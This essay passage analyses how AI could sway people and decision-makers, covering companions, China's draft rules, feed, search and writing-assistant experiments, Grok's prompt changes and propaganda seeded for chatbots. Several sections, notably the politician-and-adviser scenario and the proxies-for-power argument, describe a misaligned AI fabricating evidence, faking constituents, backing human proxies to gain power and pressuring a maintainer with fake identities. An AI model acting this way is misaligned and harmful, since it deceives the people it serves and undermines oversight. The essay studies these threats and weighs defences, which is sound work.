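If promotion moved people by 13 points with the warm AI and 10 with the plain one, the relationship would have added 3 points. Suppose answers have a standard deviation of about 20 points after adjusting for people's initial views. The study would then need about 1,400 people in each of its four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the 3-point difference. The total of 5,600 is nearly three times as many people as in Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial. The study would also raise an ethical problem, because the researchers would have to encourage an attachment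 and then exploit it.

Until someone runs such a trial, the safest conclusion is that companions have an advantage because they talk with their users often. When conversations happen daily, the effect of one has less time to fade before the next, even if the relationship doesn't make each conversation more persuasive. It is not known whether users' attachment to a companion adds to its influence.

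### China's rules on human-like AI

China has gone further than most countries in treating emotional relationships with AI as a separate problem. Its rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. The country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, had published a draft for comment in December 2025. The draft covered services that imitate a human personality and engage people emotionally, and it prohibited providers from designing them with the goal of replacing social contact, controlling users psychologically or making them dependent.

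Several of the draft's provisions correspond to steps in the argument about influence. The draft banned "emotional traps" that lead users into unreasonable decisions. It required companion services to let people leave easily, which would rule out the manipulative goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues found in their audit. Providers would have to watch for signs of dependence, remind people that they were talking to an AI, and suggest a break after two hours of continuous use. If a user threatened suicide, a human would have to take over the conversation. The draft also limited the use of people's conversations for training and required providers to give notice before shutting down a service.

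Some of these measures have better support than others. An easy exit has no downside for users and stops a tactic that researchers have documented. A reminder that the companion is an AI may do little, because most users already know this and become attached anyway. The two-hour limit would not have affected anyone in the trials, where people grew attached with 5 to 10 minutes of use a day. To detect dependence, a company has to analyse its users' emotions, which gives it the information it would need to manipulate them.

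The draft also called for providers to train their systems on data that reflects "core socialist values". The same rules that forbid companies to manipulate users emotionally would therefore have companions reflect values the state has chosen. A government that wanted to persuade people through companions would have little need to manipulate their emotions if every companion in the country already had the same slant.

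## Influence on a few key decision-makers

A system that swayed only a few dozen people could matter as much as a political campaign or companion app that has small effects on many people, if the decisions of those few dozen bind everyone else. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* notes that only a few organisations develop frontier AI, and that a small number of people lead them. Adding the ministers who could regulate these companies, the legislators on the relevant committees and their staff still leaves a list short enough for a persuader to study each person. The staff matter more than their rank suggests, because a legislator with little time for a bill will usually read someone else's summary of it.

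When a decision is close, even fewer people need to be persuaded. Suppose a committee is about to approve a safety rule by five votes to four. Anyone who wants to stop it has to change only one of the five supporters' votes. If each supporter has a 10% chance of being persuaded, independently of the others, the chance that at least one switches is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The rule would then fail, assuming nobody is trying equally hard to win over the four opponents.

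### The politician and the longtime adviser

The most detailed account of how this might work is Cody Rushing's 2026 essay *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*. Rushing had run tabletop exercises that the AI 2027 team designed, in which players decide how persuasive AI would be once it beats people at all remote work and makes AI research 100 times faster. He thinks most players guess too low because they imagine a salesman, and he asks readers to imagine instead an adviser they have every reason to trust.

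In his example, an AI wants a busy politician to believe that a longtime adviser is secretly working against them. It has already earned the politician's trust. It once raised concerns about an infrastructure bill, the politician dismissed them, and the state ended up spending $40 million on emergency repairs. The AI then spent hours helping limit the political damage, and the politician learned to listen when it disagreed.

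The accusation builds up over a month. The AI makes it directly, in its usual helpful tone. The chief of staff mentions that the adviser has hardly been at work and leaves much of his job to his own AI. A think tank report includes graphs, which an AI fabricated, showing that his foreign policy suggestions have turned out badly. The politician gets angry emails, some from constituents who don't exist, about an issue the adviser said to ignore. When the politician asks for the evidence on the other side, the AI provides the weakest it can find. Half a dozen sources now seem to agree, but they all trace back to the same AI, so together they are little more evidence than a single source would be.

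Rushing doubts that the politician would become suspicious, because the false claim looks just like the many surprising claims that turned out to be true. He doesn't think an AI could convince people of absolutely anything, such as that 1 + 1 = 3, but it would only need to convince them of things slightly outside what they would normally consider. It could often do this by highlighting some facts and leaving out others.

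The politician's mistake is easy to make. A thousand good answers are strong evidence that an AI is competent but poor evidence that it is honest, because an AI that planned to lie only once, on an important occasion, would have given the same answers. The AI also earned its reputation on subjects like infrastructure, where events eventually show who was right, and nothing comparable will settle whether a colleague is loyal.

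The example depends on some pessimistic assumptions, which Rushing states openly: the AI is trying to deceive people, different AI systems may cooperate in the deception, and nobody has taken precautions. It also depends on the politician never properly discussing the accusation with the adviser, who would have a strong motive to check the graphs.

### Backing several people and keeping the winners

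*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* grew out of an argument between two friends about whether an AI could gain power by persuading people. One thought that there is roughly an efficient market for power, meaning that nobody leaves an easy route to power unused, and that people resist anyone who seems to be acquiring too much. In response, the essay cites Napoleon, Lenin and Hitler as examples of how one person can take control of a country. An AI could do the same through a human proxy, someone who takes power with its help and acts in its interests. More realistically, it would support many ambitious people, give up on those who got nowhere, and put more effort into the rest.

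This is mainly a reply to the objection that dictators were lucky. Lenin failed for years until a war gave him his opportunity, and plenty of people with similar ambitions never got one. The essay accepts that luck plays a part but argues that an AI could afford to wait, help to destabilise a country, and try many times. If each proxy has a probability p of success and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one of n proxies succeeds is

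1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With a 1% chance each, 100 proxies would give a 63% chance of at least one success, and 300 would give 95%.

Nobody knows whether 1% is a realistic figure, and the proxies would clearly not succeed or fail independently. They would depend on the same political conditions, and a journalist who exposed one would make people suspicious of the others. Adding proxies therefore raises the chance of success by less than the formula implies, and each one also raises the chance of discovery.

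The essay suggests that the heads of AI companies would be the first targets, and that they would be easier to convince than most people because they got where they are by expecting AI to turn out well and tend to be fond of what they have built. Winning over one of them would give an AI access to nearly a billion chatbot users and to the software that the company's models write for everyone else. The essay seems right about the access such a person could provide, but its claim that they would be easy to convince is less convincing. Someone can be very optimistic about AI and still reject a particular model's suggestions, and these people employ safety teams to tell them when a model misbehaves.

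In the comments, one reader described a more modest version. A likeable but not especially clever AI might attract several talented people, who grow attached to it and work together to improve it or introduce it to a politician. The users who protested over GPT-4o organised themselves in a similar way. But the reader noted that the security experts and engineers who would be most useful seem unusually resistant to such attachments.

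### Advisers, rivals and a missing step

A commenter on Rushing's essay objected that AI systems would be in much the same position as today's technical advisers. Human advisers often have their own aims. They exaggerate the threats their field deals with, or have political biases, and politicians sometimes trust them too much or too little. This is a problem, but it hasn't destroyed democracies. The commenter expected AI to be much worse only if it were superintelligent at persuasion or decision-making, or if events became so confusing that politicians had to defer to it on nearly everything.

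Rushing replied that he had very capable systems in mind. He expects an AI to combine the roles of executive assistant and top adviser, influence many decision-makers at once, and summarise much of what they read. With human advisers, the politician still does most of the important thinking about whether the advice is true and what the adviser stands to gain. Rushing was vaguer about what the AI would persuade people to do. He had no single catastrophic decision in mind, but suggested that many smaller ones, such as distrusting a particular adviser, could together be catastrophic.

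By the end, the two mostly agreed. The commenter accepted that politicians would be tempted to defer to such an AI on every question of strategy, but thought it odd to call this persuasion. Experiments that measure how much a chatbot changes people's opinions in conversation could miss this danger completely, because a politician can defer to an adviser who never argues for anything.

The friend's objection about the market for power was that people adapt. Vulnerable software stays vulnerable until somebody fixes it, whereas people notice strange events and push back. Rushing discusses a similar objection, that the victims of a lie will speak up. He answers that the AI may filter out what they write, and that a politician who does hear them may treat their complaint as one argument against many. He mentions as a precedent how long tobacco executives maintained that smoking was safe, but this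 is weak because they had a financial reason to say so, whether or not anybody had deceived them.

Rivals are most likely to resist when somebody visibly loses, as the adviser does in Rushing's example. An AI that helps everyone but helps one side slightly more is harder to resist, as in Kastner's AI Futures Project scenario about a chief executive with a secretly loyal AI. The commenter who compared that AI's position to TikTok's guessed, with low confidence, that a weaker AI than the one in the story could multiply the chief executive's odds of taking over by at most 10.

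The importance of a factor of 10 in the odds depends on the starting point. It would raise a 0.1% chance to about 1%, but a 10% chance to about 53%. Kastner pointed out that his character already has power and prestige when the story begins. The commenter answered that if such a person had a 10% chance without any secret help, that would already be alarming. They also conceded that an AI with wildly superhuman political skill, which AI 2027 assumes, would probably succeed. The remaining dispute is mostly about how capable the AI would be.

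The other objection in the thread was that the argument skipped the step from nudging large groups to directing one chosen person. Kastner had suggested that an AI could learn which subtle emotional triggers work on each individual. That would supply the missing step, but the suggestion isn't evidence that the ability exists.

Results from groups do help if a persuader has several suitable targets. Hackenburg and colleagues' AI won over nearly half of a policy's initial opponents, a rate that would give someone who needed to persuade any one of ten officials very good odds. The chance of persuading a particular official would be roughly even, and probably worse, because officials have often defended their positions in public for years.

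An AI can also influence a chosen person without out-arguing them. Another commenter suggested that an AI working inside an AI company could bias the results of its experiments so that managers reached the conclusion it wanted by themselves. In Kastner's story, an AI exaggerates the risks of seizing more power to stop members of an oversight committee from trying. It is presumably easier to talk nervous people out of a risky plan than into one. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported a real case in which an AI agent used fake identities to pressure a software maintainer, who refused.

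### How officials use AI

Rushing's argument depends on decision-makers using AI heavily, and he rejects the idea that governments will be slow to adopt it. The American armed forces have adopted it quickly. GenAI.mil, the Defense Department's platform for unclassified work, offers Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok. Nine months after its launch, it had over 1.7 million users from a workforce of more than 3 million, according to Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026). Graham (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* that the platform reached that weekly figure in September 2026.

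They use it mainly for work that involves a lot of documents, including planning and policy. Nine writers in one Army corps used the platform to produce a complete set of exercise orders in six weeks, a job that would normally take a much larger staff six to nine months. Officials don't intend to use the platform's models in combat, and the department is developing separate systems for that. Pentagon officials also use AI to write reports for Congress, according to *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026).

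Many of the people who receive those reports use the same chatbots. The New Republic's *Tommy Tuberville Brags He Talks to ChatGPT*, drawing on Washington Post reporting, describes congressional staff using AI for speeches, hearing questions and amendments. Tuberville, a Republican senator, asks ChatGPT about health programmes while driving around Alabama, and compares this to talking to an expert who may not be completely correct. Congress has rules about such uses, but most of the staff who spoke to the Post didn't know them.

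Even politicians who promote AI differ a good deal in how they use it. Tech.eu's *AI minister shuns ChatGPT for ministerial business* (2026) reports that neither Britain's technology secretary nor its AI minister had used a chatbot for ministerial business since taking office in September 2025. The previous technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had asked ChatGPT for policy advice.

Lobbyists use chatbots to write bills too. The lawyers who draft legislation for the House of Representatives increasingly receive AI-written text from congressional staff and lobby groups, according to Mixnews' *ChatGPT и Claude всё чаще пишут законопроекты для Конгресса США* (2026), which relays a Politico report. Checking this text can take longer than writing the bill from scratch. For example, an AI might define "state" in a way that accidentally excludes the District of Columbia from a federal programme.

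These lawyers would be well placed to notice a slant, whether deliberate or accidental. But in the last Congress the office prepared more than 30,000 bills with 61 lawyers, nearly 500 per lawyer. If the workload keeps growing, members may be tempted to introduce AI-written bills without consulting the lawyers.

This evidence shows that officials often use AI, but not that AI changes their decisions. Two features of current systems also make Rushing's example less likely for now. First, officials can choose between several companies' models. For example, the European Parliament is building a platform with models from OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Mistral (Stanciuc, 2026, *European Parliament builds its own AI platform for MEPs*). A politician and a chief of staff who use different systems are less likely to be told the same lie.

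The second is restricted access to data. NPR's *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (2026) reports that Senate staff have three approved chatbots, none of which can independently open their email or shared folders. The Senate has also not authorised AI agents, which complete tasks on their own. NPR quotes critics who consider these restrictions backward, and they may be right about the lost productivity. But the restrictions also make it much harder for an AI to spend a month building a case against a staff member, because it can't read the office's messages.

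### Whether advice changes decisions

Experiments on advice suggest that people can find an AI convincing without acting differently. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people to decide about a donation after discussing it with a chatbot, discussing it with another person, or getting no advice. People rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, and the chatbots gave more facts and justified their recommendations more often. Donations did not differ between the three groups.

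That result fits the earlier finding that changes in attitudes and behaviour don't go together. But some people may still have followed the advice. If some advisers encouraged giving and others discouraged it, the effects could have cancelled out in the average.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports a broader experiment with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision from economics and the social sciences. On average, AI advice did move people away from their initial inclinations. Most experts the researchers surveyed had predicted the opposite, presumably because they expected a flattering AI to reinforce what people already thought. Making the AI more sycophantic weakened the effect, but the information in its advice usually mattered more.

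This is mostly good news, because it suggests a politician's AI wouldn't simply tell them what they wanted to hear. But it also means people listen to an AI that disagrees with them, which is what the AI in Rushing's example relies on. The effect was larger among people who used AI more often in their own lives. People may learn to trust AI as they use it, or those who already trust AI may use it more.

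Neither study tested ministers or generals, who have more at stake than experimental participants, know more about the subject, and can ask their staff for a second opinion. Researchers could test officials by adapting the design of *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), in which people first chose how to invest a pension and then saw one of two different AI recommendations, assigned at random. Comparing the final choices of the two groups gives the share of the advice that gets through:

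share = difference in final choices ÷ difference in recommendations.

If one AI recommended spending 20% more on a programme than the other did, and the officials who saw its advice chose to spend 8% more than those who saw the other's, then 40% of the difference in advice would have carried over into their decisions. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) describes a game in which people play city managers and receive advice from an AI or a human expert. The game would be a suitable setting for measuring this share, because real officials could play it without putting actual decisions at risk.

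Even a careful trial of this kind would measure only honest advice in a single session. Rushing's example depends on trust built over months of useful work, so researchers would need to measure the share again with an AI the official had long relied on.

### Tailoring the message to one person

An AI that targets a few people can learn a great deal about each of them. So far, though, experiments have found little benefit from using personal information, including Hackenburg and colleagues' study of political issues and the Zurich experiment on r/ChangeMyView. In the Zurich experiment, 18% of the replies that used personal information about the other user changed that user's mind, compared with 17% of generic replies. The experiment included only 478 replies, so it could have missed a difference of several percentage points, but there is no sign of a large one.

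Knowing who people are may be less useful than knowing why they believe something. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, knowing people's reasons was enough to make a single message effective. A persuader who knew that a minister opposed a rule because of one specific cost could concentrate on that cost, while knowing the minister's age and party would help much less.

An assistant that manages somebody's work would also know far more than the AIs in these experiments were told. One congressional staffer told the Post that he had given Claude all his phone contacts and years of text messages so it could build a database of reporters showing which stories each had accepted. A lobbyist would pay well for a similar record of which arguments had worked on a senator. Such a record could help an AI choose whom to approach, when, and through which colleague. The experiments on personalised messages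 don't test any of this.

### Letters from people who don't exist

Legislators also hear from the public, so an AI can reach them even if they never use a chatbot. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University tested this in 2020 and describe the results in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. Students wrote letters for and against various policies, and GPT-3, then the leading language model, wrote more using these as examples. The researchers sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 American state legislators and compared how often they replied to the students' letters and to GPT-3's.

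The response rate was only about 2 percentage points lower for the AI's emails. There was almost no difference on gun control and health policy, but the rate was about 4 points lower for the AI's emails on policing, reproductive rights and taxes. Some of the AI's emails contained obvious mistakes, including one that introduced its author as Rebecca Johnson, a single father, which made at least one legislator suspicious. Current models write much better than GPT-3 and would probably make fewer such mistakes.

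This is one of the few experiments on AI influence that involved real politicians, but it measured whether they replied, and an office can answer a letter politely without changing its position. In *Lawmakers struggle to recognize AI-generated emails, study finds*, Kreps told The Hill that letters and emails are known to influence which issues legislators take up. Fake letters might therefore make an issue seem urgent without changing anyone's mind about it.

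Public consultations have had a similar problem for years. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on its plan to change the rules on net neutrality, which require internet providers to treat all traffic equally. It received 21.7 million comments. An organised campaign against net neutrality generated more than 8 million of them, and a single student who supported net neutrality used a script to submit another 7 million. The manipulation was easy to spot because only 6% of the comments were unique. A language model could now write millions of different comments.

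Officials are also starting to use AI to read the responses. *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a British government tool called Consult, which sorted more than 50,000 responses on the water industry into themes in about two hours. The sorting cost £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. This is a large saving, but sorting by theme doesn't reveal whether a popular theme comes from thousands of people or one person using a chatbot.

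Chris Schmitz, a researcher at the Hertie School in Berlin, told Stokel-Walker that governments could prevent a flood of submissions by letting each citizen make only one. They would have to check people's identities, which might discourage some from taking part. The rule also wouldn't reduce the workload if AI led many more real people to respond. One tool in the UK already helps people object to planning applications.

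Kreps and Kriner suggest that legislators should rely more on polls and public meetings, and less on the volume of mail. This would make fake letters less effective, but it would also reduce the influence of real ones. People used to show how much they cared about an issue by making the effort to write, which no longer works once legislators can't tell which letters took effort.

### Protecting the people who decide

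Rushing proposes several precautions for AI that governments use directly. Governments could avoid giving one system a large memory shared across many departments, so that its copies would find it harder to coordinate. They could also have AI systems with conflicting goals check each other's work. Outside researchers could test models for lies and publicise what they find.

He doubts that these would be enough. Two AI systems that contradict each other might leave a politician confused, or loyal to the one they liked better. Politicians who slow down to check everything may lose out to rivals who don't.

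That last worry is more persuasive for routine work than for the decisions in his example. A politician makes few decisions as serious as dismissing a longtime adviser, so checking those carefully would take little time. The office could require evidence that someone found without using the AI, and let the adviser respond to the accusation. Neither step requires knowing whether the AI is honest.

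## Control over what people read and see

AI systems now arrange the information in many of the places where an office would look for evidence from outside its own AI. They order search results and social media posts, condense long documents into a paragraph and suggest the next words of an email. This is information control, and it influences what people believe without making an argument. Someone who sees five accurate stories about crime and none about wages will probably come to think that crime is the bigger problem.

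Control over what people read and see is also harder to resist than persuasion in a conversation. People can question a persuader or walk away, but they can't object to an article they were never shown.

### Who sets the behaviour

| What people use | What the AI decides | Who sets its behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Social media feed | Which posts come first and which stay out of sight | The platform's owner and engineers, plus the user's own clicks |
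| Search engine | The order of results and the summary above them | The search company, plus site owners who tailor pages to rank well |
| Chatbot | Which facts, sources and caveats go into an answer | The developer, plus any business that builds a product on the model |
| Summaries of emails, documents or news | What to leave out | The software supplier, often using another company's model |
| Writing assistant | Which words to suggest next | The supplier, and sometimes the writer's employer |

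Most of the people in the last column have no political aim. Feeds generally favour posts that users are likely to react to, so a feed can become slanted without anyone intending it. But an owner who wanted a slant would need help from only a few employees.

A chatbot's developer can slant its answers through training or through the system prompt, a set of written instructions that the model receives before every conversation. Training shapes the model's general behaviour and takes a lot of time and computing power, while editing the system prompt takes minutes. Governments can also require chatbots to behave in certain ways, as China's draft rules on AI companions would have done.

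### Null results from Facebook and Instagram

The best evidence comes from social media feeds, because researchers can randomly change what real users see. During the 2020 US election, Meta worked with outside academics on a set of large experiments. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports on one of these, which moved some Facebook and Instagram users from the normal feed to a feed that showed the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil content. After three months, their political knowledge, hostility to the other party and views on issues had not detectably changed.

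In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) cut the content that 23,377 Facebook users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. They again found no measurable change in attitudes. A third experiment removed reshared posts. The Niskanen Center's interview with Guess, *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*, reports that none of the three changes altered political attitudes.

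Anyone who thinks feeds control people's politics has to explain the results of these large, careful studies. One possible explanation is that each change to the feed altered too many things at once. A chronological feed removes some hostile posts but adds untrustworthy ones, and the two effects could offset each other. Another possible explanation is that feeds had already shaped people's politics by 2020.

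### Turning X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested the second explanation without the platform's cooperation. In 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. The researchers paid 4,965 active American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. Some had to switch feeds and others kept the one they had, so the experiment measured the effects of turning the algorithm on and turning it off separately.

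Turning the algorithm on moved people's political attitudes to the right, while turning it off had no detectable effect on them, as in the Meta study. Among users who started with the chronological feed, 25.2% of those who switched to the algorithm called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed. The shares with a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, were 40.9% and 33.4%. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations, which is small but fairly clear statistically (P = 0.004). Party loyalty and hostility to the other side didn't move in either direction.

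The difference probably arose because the algorithm changed whom people followed. Users who switched to it began following more conservative activists, and kept seeing those accounts' posts in a chronological feed. In the chronological feeds of people who had spent the seven weeks with the algorithm, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher than in those of the other group. If this is right, a law that gave everybody the option of a chronological feed would do little for people who had already used an algorithmic feed for years.

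Gauthier and colleagues can't rule out that the result reflects differences between the people in the two groups. Only 24% of participants had been using the chronological feed, which they had to choose themselves, and people who do that may respond differently to new content. Adjusting for age, education and similar characteristics didn't remove the difference between the groups, but personality could still explain it. The shift also seems to have come from Republicans and independents, with Democrats' views largely unaffected.

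Out of every 100 posts, the algorithm showed only two or three more conservative ones than the chronological feed did, and about one more liberal one. The largest political change was a fall in posts from news organisations, from about 27 in 100 to 11. The experiment doesn't show how much of the shift in opinion came from seeing more posts from activists and how much came from seeing fewer from news organisations. The slant also doesn't prove that X's owner, Elon Musk, wanted it, since an earlier study found that the algorithm already favoured right-wing content in 2016, years before he bought the company.

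### Reranking a feed on purpose

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) came close to testing what would happen if someone set out to change people's feelings through a feed. They recruited 1,256 X users in the summer of 2024 and had them install a browser extension that sent each person's feed to a language model. The model scored political posts on eight signs of hostility to opponents or to democracy, such as support for undemocratic practices, and flagged any post with at least four. About a tenth of the posts people normally saw were flagged.

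After leaving feeds unchanged for three days, the extension spent a week moving these posts far down the feed for some people and adding extra ones for others. People who saw fewer became about 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more became about 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates are imprecise, with confidence intervals that nearly reach zero. Piccardi and colleagues compare the changes to about three years of the long-run rise in American partisan hostility. The changes may be less durable than that comparison suggests, because the final survey took place the day after the experiment ended. Anger and sadness also changed while people were scrolling, but not in the final survey.

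Adding hostile posts took much less effort than removing them. The extension inserted about 11 posts per person per day, into feeds where people viewed an average of 158, and this had at least as large an effect as hiding nearly all hostile posts. When asked whether the extension had affected their experience of X, 74.2% of participants said they had noticed nothing. The changes had no detectable effect on how much people used the site, so an owner could make them without an obvious loss of business.

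Earlier researchers could reorder posts by date or source, but nobody could employ enough people to judge the tone of every political post before it appeared. Piccardi and colleagues used a language model to do this, with a delay of about three seconds. They see it as a way to make feeds less divisive, and it is, but someone could use the same software to make them more divisive.

### Search results and summaries

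Search rankings can have a larger immediate effect, at least in the laboratory. In 2015, the psychologist Robert Epstein and his colleague Ronald Robertson published five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. Participants researched two candidates using a mock search engine. In the American experiments, everyone could open the same 30 web pages, and only the order differed. Some people saw pages that favoured one candidate at the top, and others saw pages that favoured the rival. Biased rankings shifted voting preferences by 20% or more, and many people showed no sign of noticing the bias. Placing one page that favoured the other candidate near the top helped to hide it.

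The 20% is a relative increase, so if 50 people out of 100 leaned towards a candidate before the search, 60 did afterwards. It is also close to a best case for the manipulator. Most of the American participants were choosing between Australian politicians they knew almost nothing about, had only one source, and gave their answers straight after reading. The Indian experiment used real voters during a campaign, but the researchers measured their intentions after a single search. Voters would go on to hear about the candidates from family, television and the campaigns.

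AI summaries control what people see more than rankings do, because the reader may never see the list of results. In March 2025, Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults and found that they clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to a Google page with an AI summary, compared with 15% when there was none. Some of this difference may come from the kinds of questions that trigger a summary. They clicked on a source inside the summary about 1% of the time. People can scroll down a biased ranking to find a lower result, but a summary that omits that result gives them no reason to look for it.

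### Words suggested to a writer

A writing assistant can influence the opinions of the person using it. In a 2023 experiment, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone. Others had an assistant, built on GPT-3, which the researchers had set up to suggest ways of continuing their sentences that favoured one side. People with an assistant were more likely to argue for its side in their posts and, in a survey afterwards, to say they held that view.

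Laziness could explain the posts, since accepting a suggestion is quicker than writing a sentence, but it doesn't so easily explain the survey, which offered no suggestions. People may infer what they think partly from what they have just written. Later experiments by an overlapping team found similar shifts on subjects that included the death penalty, and warning people about the bias didn't prevent them. These studies measured opinions soon afterwards, so the effect may fade as quickly as that of a conversation, though daily use of the same assistant could keep renewing it.

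Jillian Fisher and colleagues tested whether politically slanted chatbots could sway 299 American Democrats and Republicans. Participants gave their opinions on obscure political topics, then played a mayor dividing a budget between public services. In both tasks they consulted a chatbot that the researchers had made liberal, conservative or neutral. People moved towards a slanted chatbot's side even when that side conflicted with their own party, typically after sending only about five messages. The study was small and covered subjects on which few people had firm views, but people are also most likely to ask a chatbot for help with such subjects.

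### Grok's instructions

The best-documented case of a company changing a chatbot's political behaviour is Grok, which Musk's company xAI makes and builds into X. In February 2025, users discovered that its system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee for making the change without approval, and the company reversed it. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. The company again blamed an unauthorised change and started publishing its system prompts.

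In July 2025, xAI itself changed Grok's instructions, telling it to treat media viewpoints as biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could support them well. Within days Grok was praising Hitler, and xAI deleted posts, removed the line about political incorrectness and apologised. Shortly afterwards, users noticed that the next version sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering questions on controversial subjects.

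Those incidents show that a few people, and in one case apparently a single employee, can change the answers that millions receive. They also show that users quickly notice crude changes. None came with a measurement of whether users' opinions changed. In an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Kokotajlo argues that the white genocide episode is the wrong place to look for persuasion because it was so clumsy that it backfired. He says someone who really wanted to win votes for the Republicans would give Grok "a very slight tilt". Publishing the system prompt wouldn't reveal a tilt that came from training.

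Collier doubts that it is easy to tilt a model's answers slightly. She thinks that models from different companies, even Chinese ones, give similar answers to many controversial questions because they learned from similar text, and that attempts to change this have had limited success. Kokotajlo finds this plausible but thinks nobody outside the companies really knows. He would look for the influence in how users change, because each answer could look normal on its own.

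### Propaganda planted for chatbots to find

People outside a company can also try to change its chatbot's answers by changing the text it draws on, as the pro-Kremlin Pravda network seems to be doing. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the false stories in about a third of their answers.

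A later study in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* found far less repetition of false claims. Its researchers asked four chatbots questions about Russian disinformation, and about 5% of the answers repeated a false claim, while 8% referred to Pravda sites. NewsGuard, by contrast, chose stories it already knew the network was pushing, and some of its questions assumed the story was true or asked for help spreading it. The later study's researchers think chatbots mostly cite Pravda sites when reliable sources have written nothing on the subject.

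That explanation seems only partly right to me, but it fits how a chatbot with web search works, since the software can retrieve only what exists. A propagandist would therefore do best with minor or invented events that no newspaper has covered. A single good article on the subject is a fairly ordinary remedy, because it gives the chatbot something better to cite.

### Television and censorship

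Control of a medium was valuable long before AI, and economists have measured some of its effects. Fox News, a conservative American television channel, launched in 1996 and reached some towns years before others, largely because of its deals with local cable companies. Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan compared these towns and estimated that the channel's arrival raised the Republican share of the vote by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points between the presidential elections of 1996 and 2000. By their estimate, it convinced between 3% and 28% of its viewers to vote Republican, depending on how the audience is counted. Even the low end is larger than the average effect of about zero that Kalla and Broockman found for campaign contact.

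The same two researchers later paid regular Fox viewers to watch a rival channel, CNN, for a month in 2020. The viewers learned about events that Fox had barely covered, and some of their attitudes changed. They also became less likely to believe that Fox would report it if Trump did something wrong. This is unusually direct evidence about omission, because the viewers could not judge what Fox had left out until they watched another channel.

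Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing free software for bypassing the Chinese government's internet censorship, and followed nearly 1,800 students over 18 months. Access alone had almost no effect, because about half of the students never used the software and hardly any of the others read foreign news with it. But when the researchers also paid some students for a few months to answer quizzes based on foreign news, those students kept reading it after the payments stopped. They became better informed and more critical of the government. The censorship had worked partly because students didn't know there was foreign news they would want to read.

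These precedents support the worry about information control better than the feed experiments do. They also involve years of exposure or a complete change of source, while the feed experiments lasted weeks or months and changed part of what people saw. An AI system that handled someone's search, news and email would be more like the television channel than like the feed experiments.

### Five sources and one system

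The usual defence against a slanted source is to check another. Suppose that five sources each get a yes-or-no question wrong 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five are wrong together is

0.2⁵ = 0.00032, or 0.032%.

If all five sources repeat the answer of one AI system that is wrong 20% of the time, then all five are wrong 20% of the time. That is 625 times as often as if each source were independently wrong 20% of the time. In both cases, the reader sees five sources agreeing.

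Even a small chance that several sources depend on one system matters. If five sources are each wrong 20% of the time, and there is a 10% chance that they share a system, the chance that all five are wrong is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.00032, or about 2%. That is more than 60 times the figure for independent sources. Nearly all the risk comes from the possible shared system, so a careful reader should spend less time counting sources and more time finding out where each one got its information. If the sources do share a system, adding more copies leaves the chance that all are wrong at 20%, while adding one independent source that is also wrong 20% of the time lowers it to 4%.

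Shared sources existed before AI. Hundreds of newspapers may print the same agency report, but they usually name the agency. With AI, a think tank, a trade magazine and a constituent may all have used the same model without saying so, and their different styles and letterheads will make them look independent. Rushing's politician was in this position when half a dozen sources seemed to confirm the accusation against an adviser. This can happen without anyone planning it, since an unintentional error in a popular model could reach the same reader through five different sources.

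### What weakens the effect

Most people get their information from more than one place, including colleagues, television and prices in shops. Rival AI systems can also contradict each other, as Gemini and ChatGPT did about Allan Brooks's formula. They protect people less if Collier is right that models from different companies give similar answers to political questions.

Changing what people see also tends to affect their knowledge more than their attitudes. When researchers removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds in 2020, participants knew less about the news, but their attitudes stayed the same. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* reports on people who left Facebook during the 2022 French presidential election, and its results for news knowledge agree with earlier studies of this kind.

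I find that only partly reassuring. Sometimes knowledge is all that matters. A minister who never hears that a policy has failed elsewhere will make the same decision as one persuaded that it works. Gauthier and colleagues also found that opinions about current events changed even though party loyalty did not, so studies that measure only loyalty and hostility could miss the effect.

### What Kokotajlo predicted in 2021

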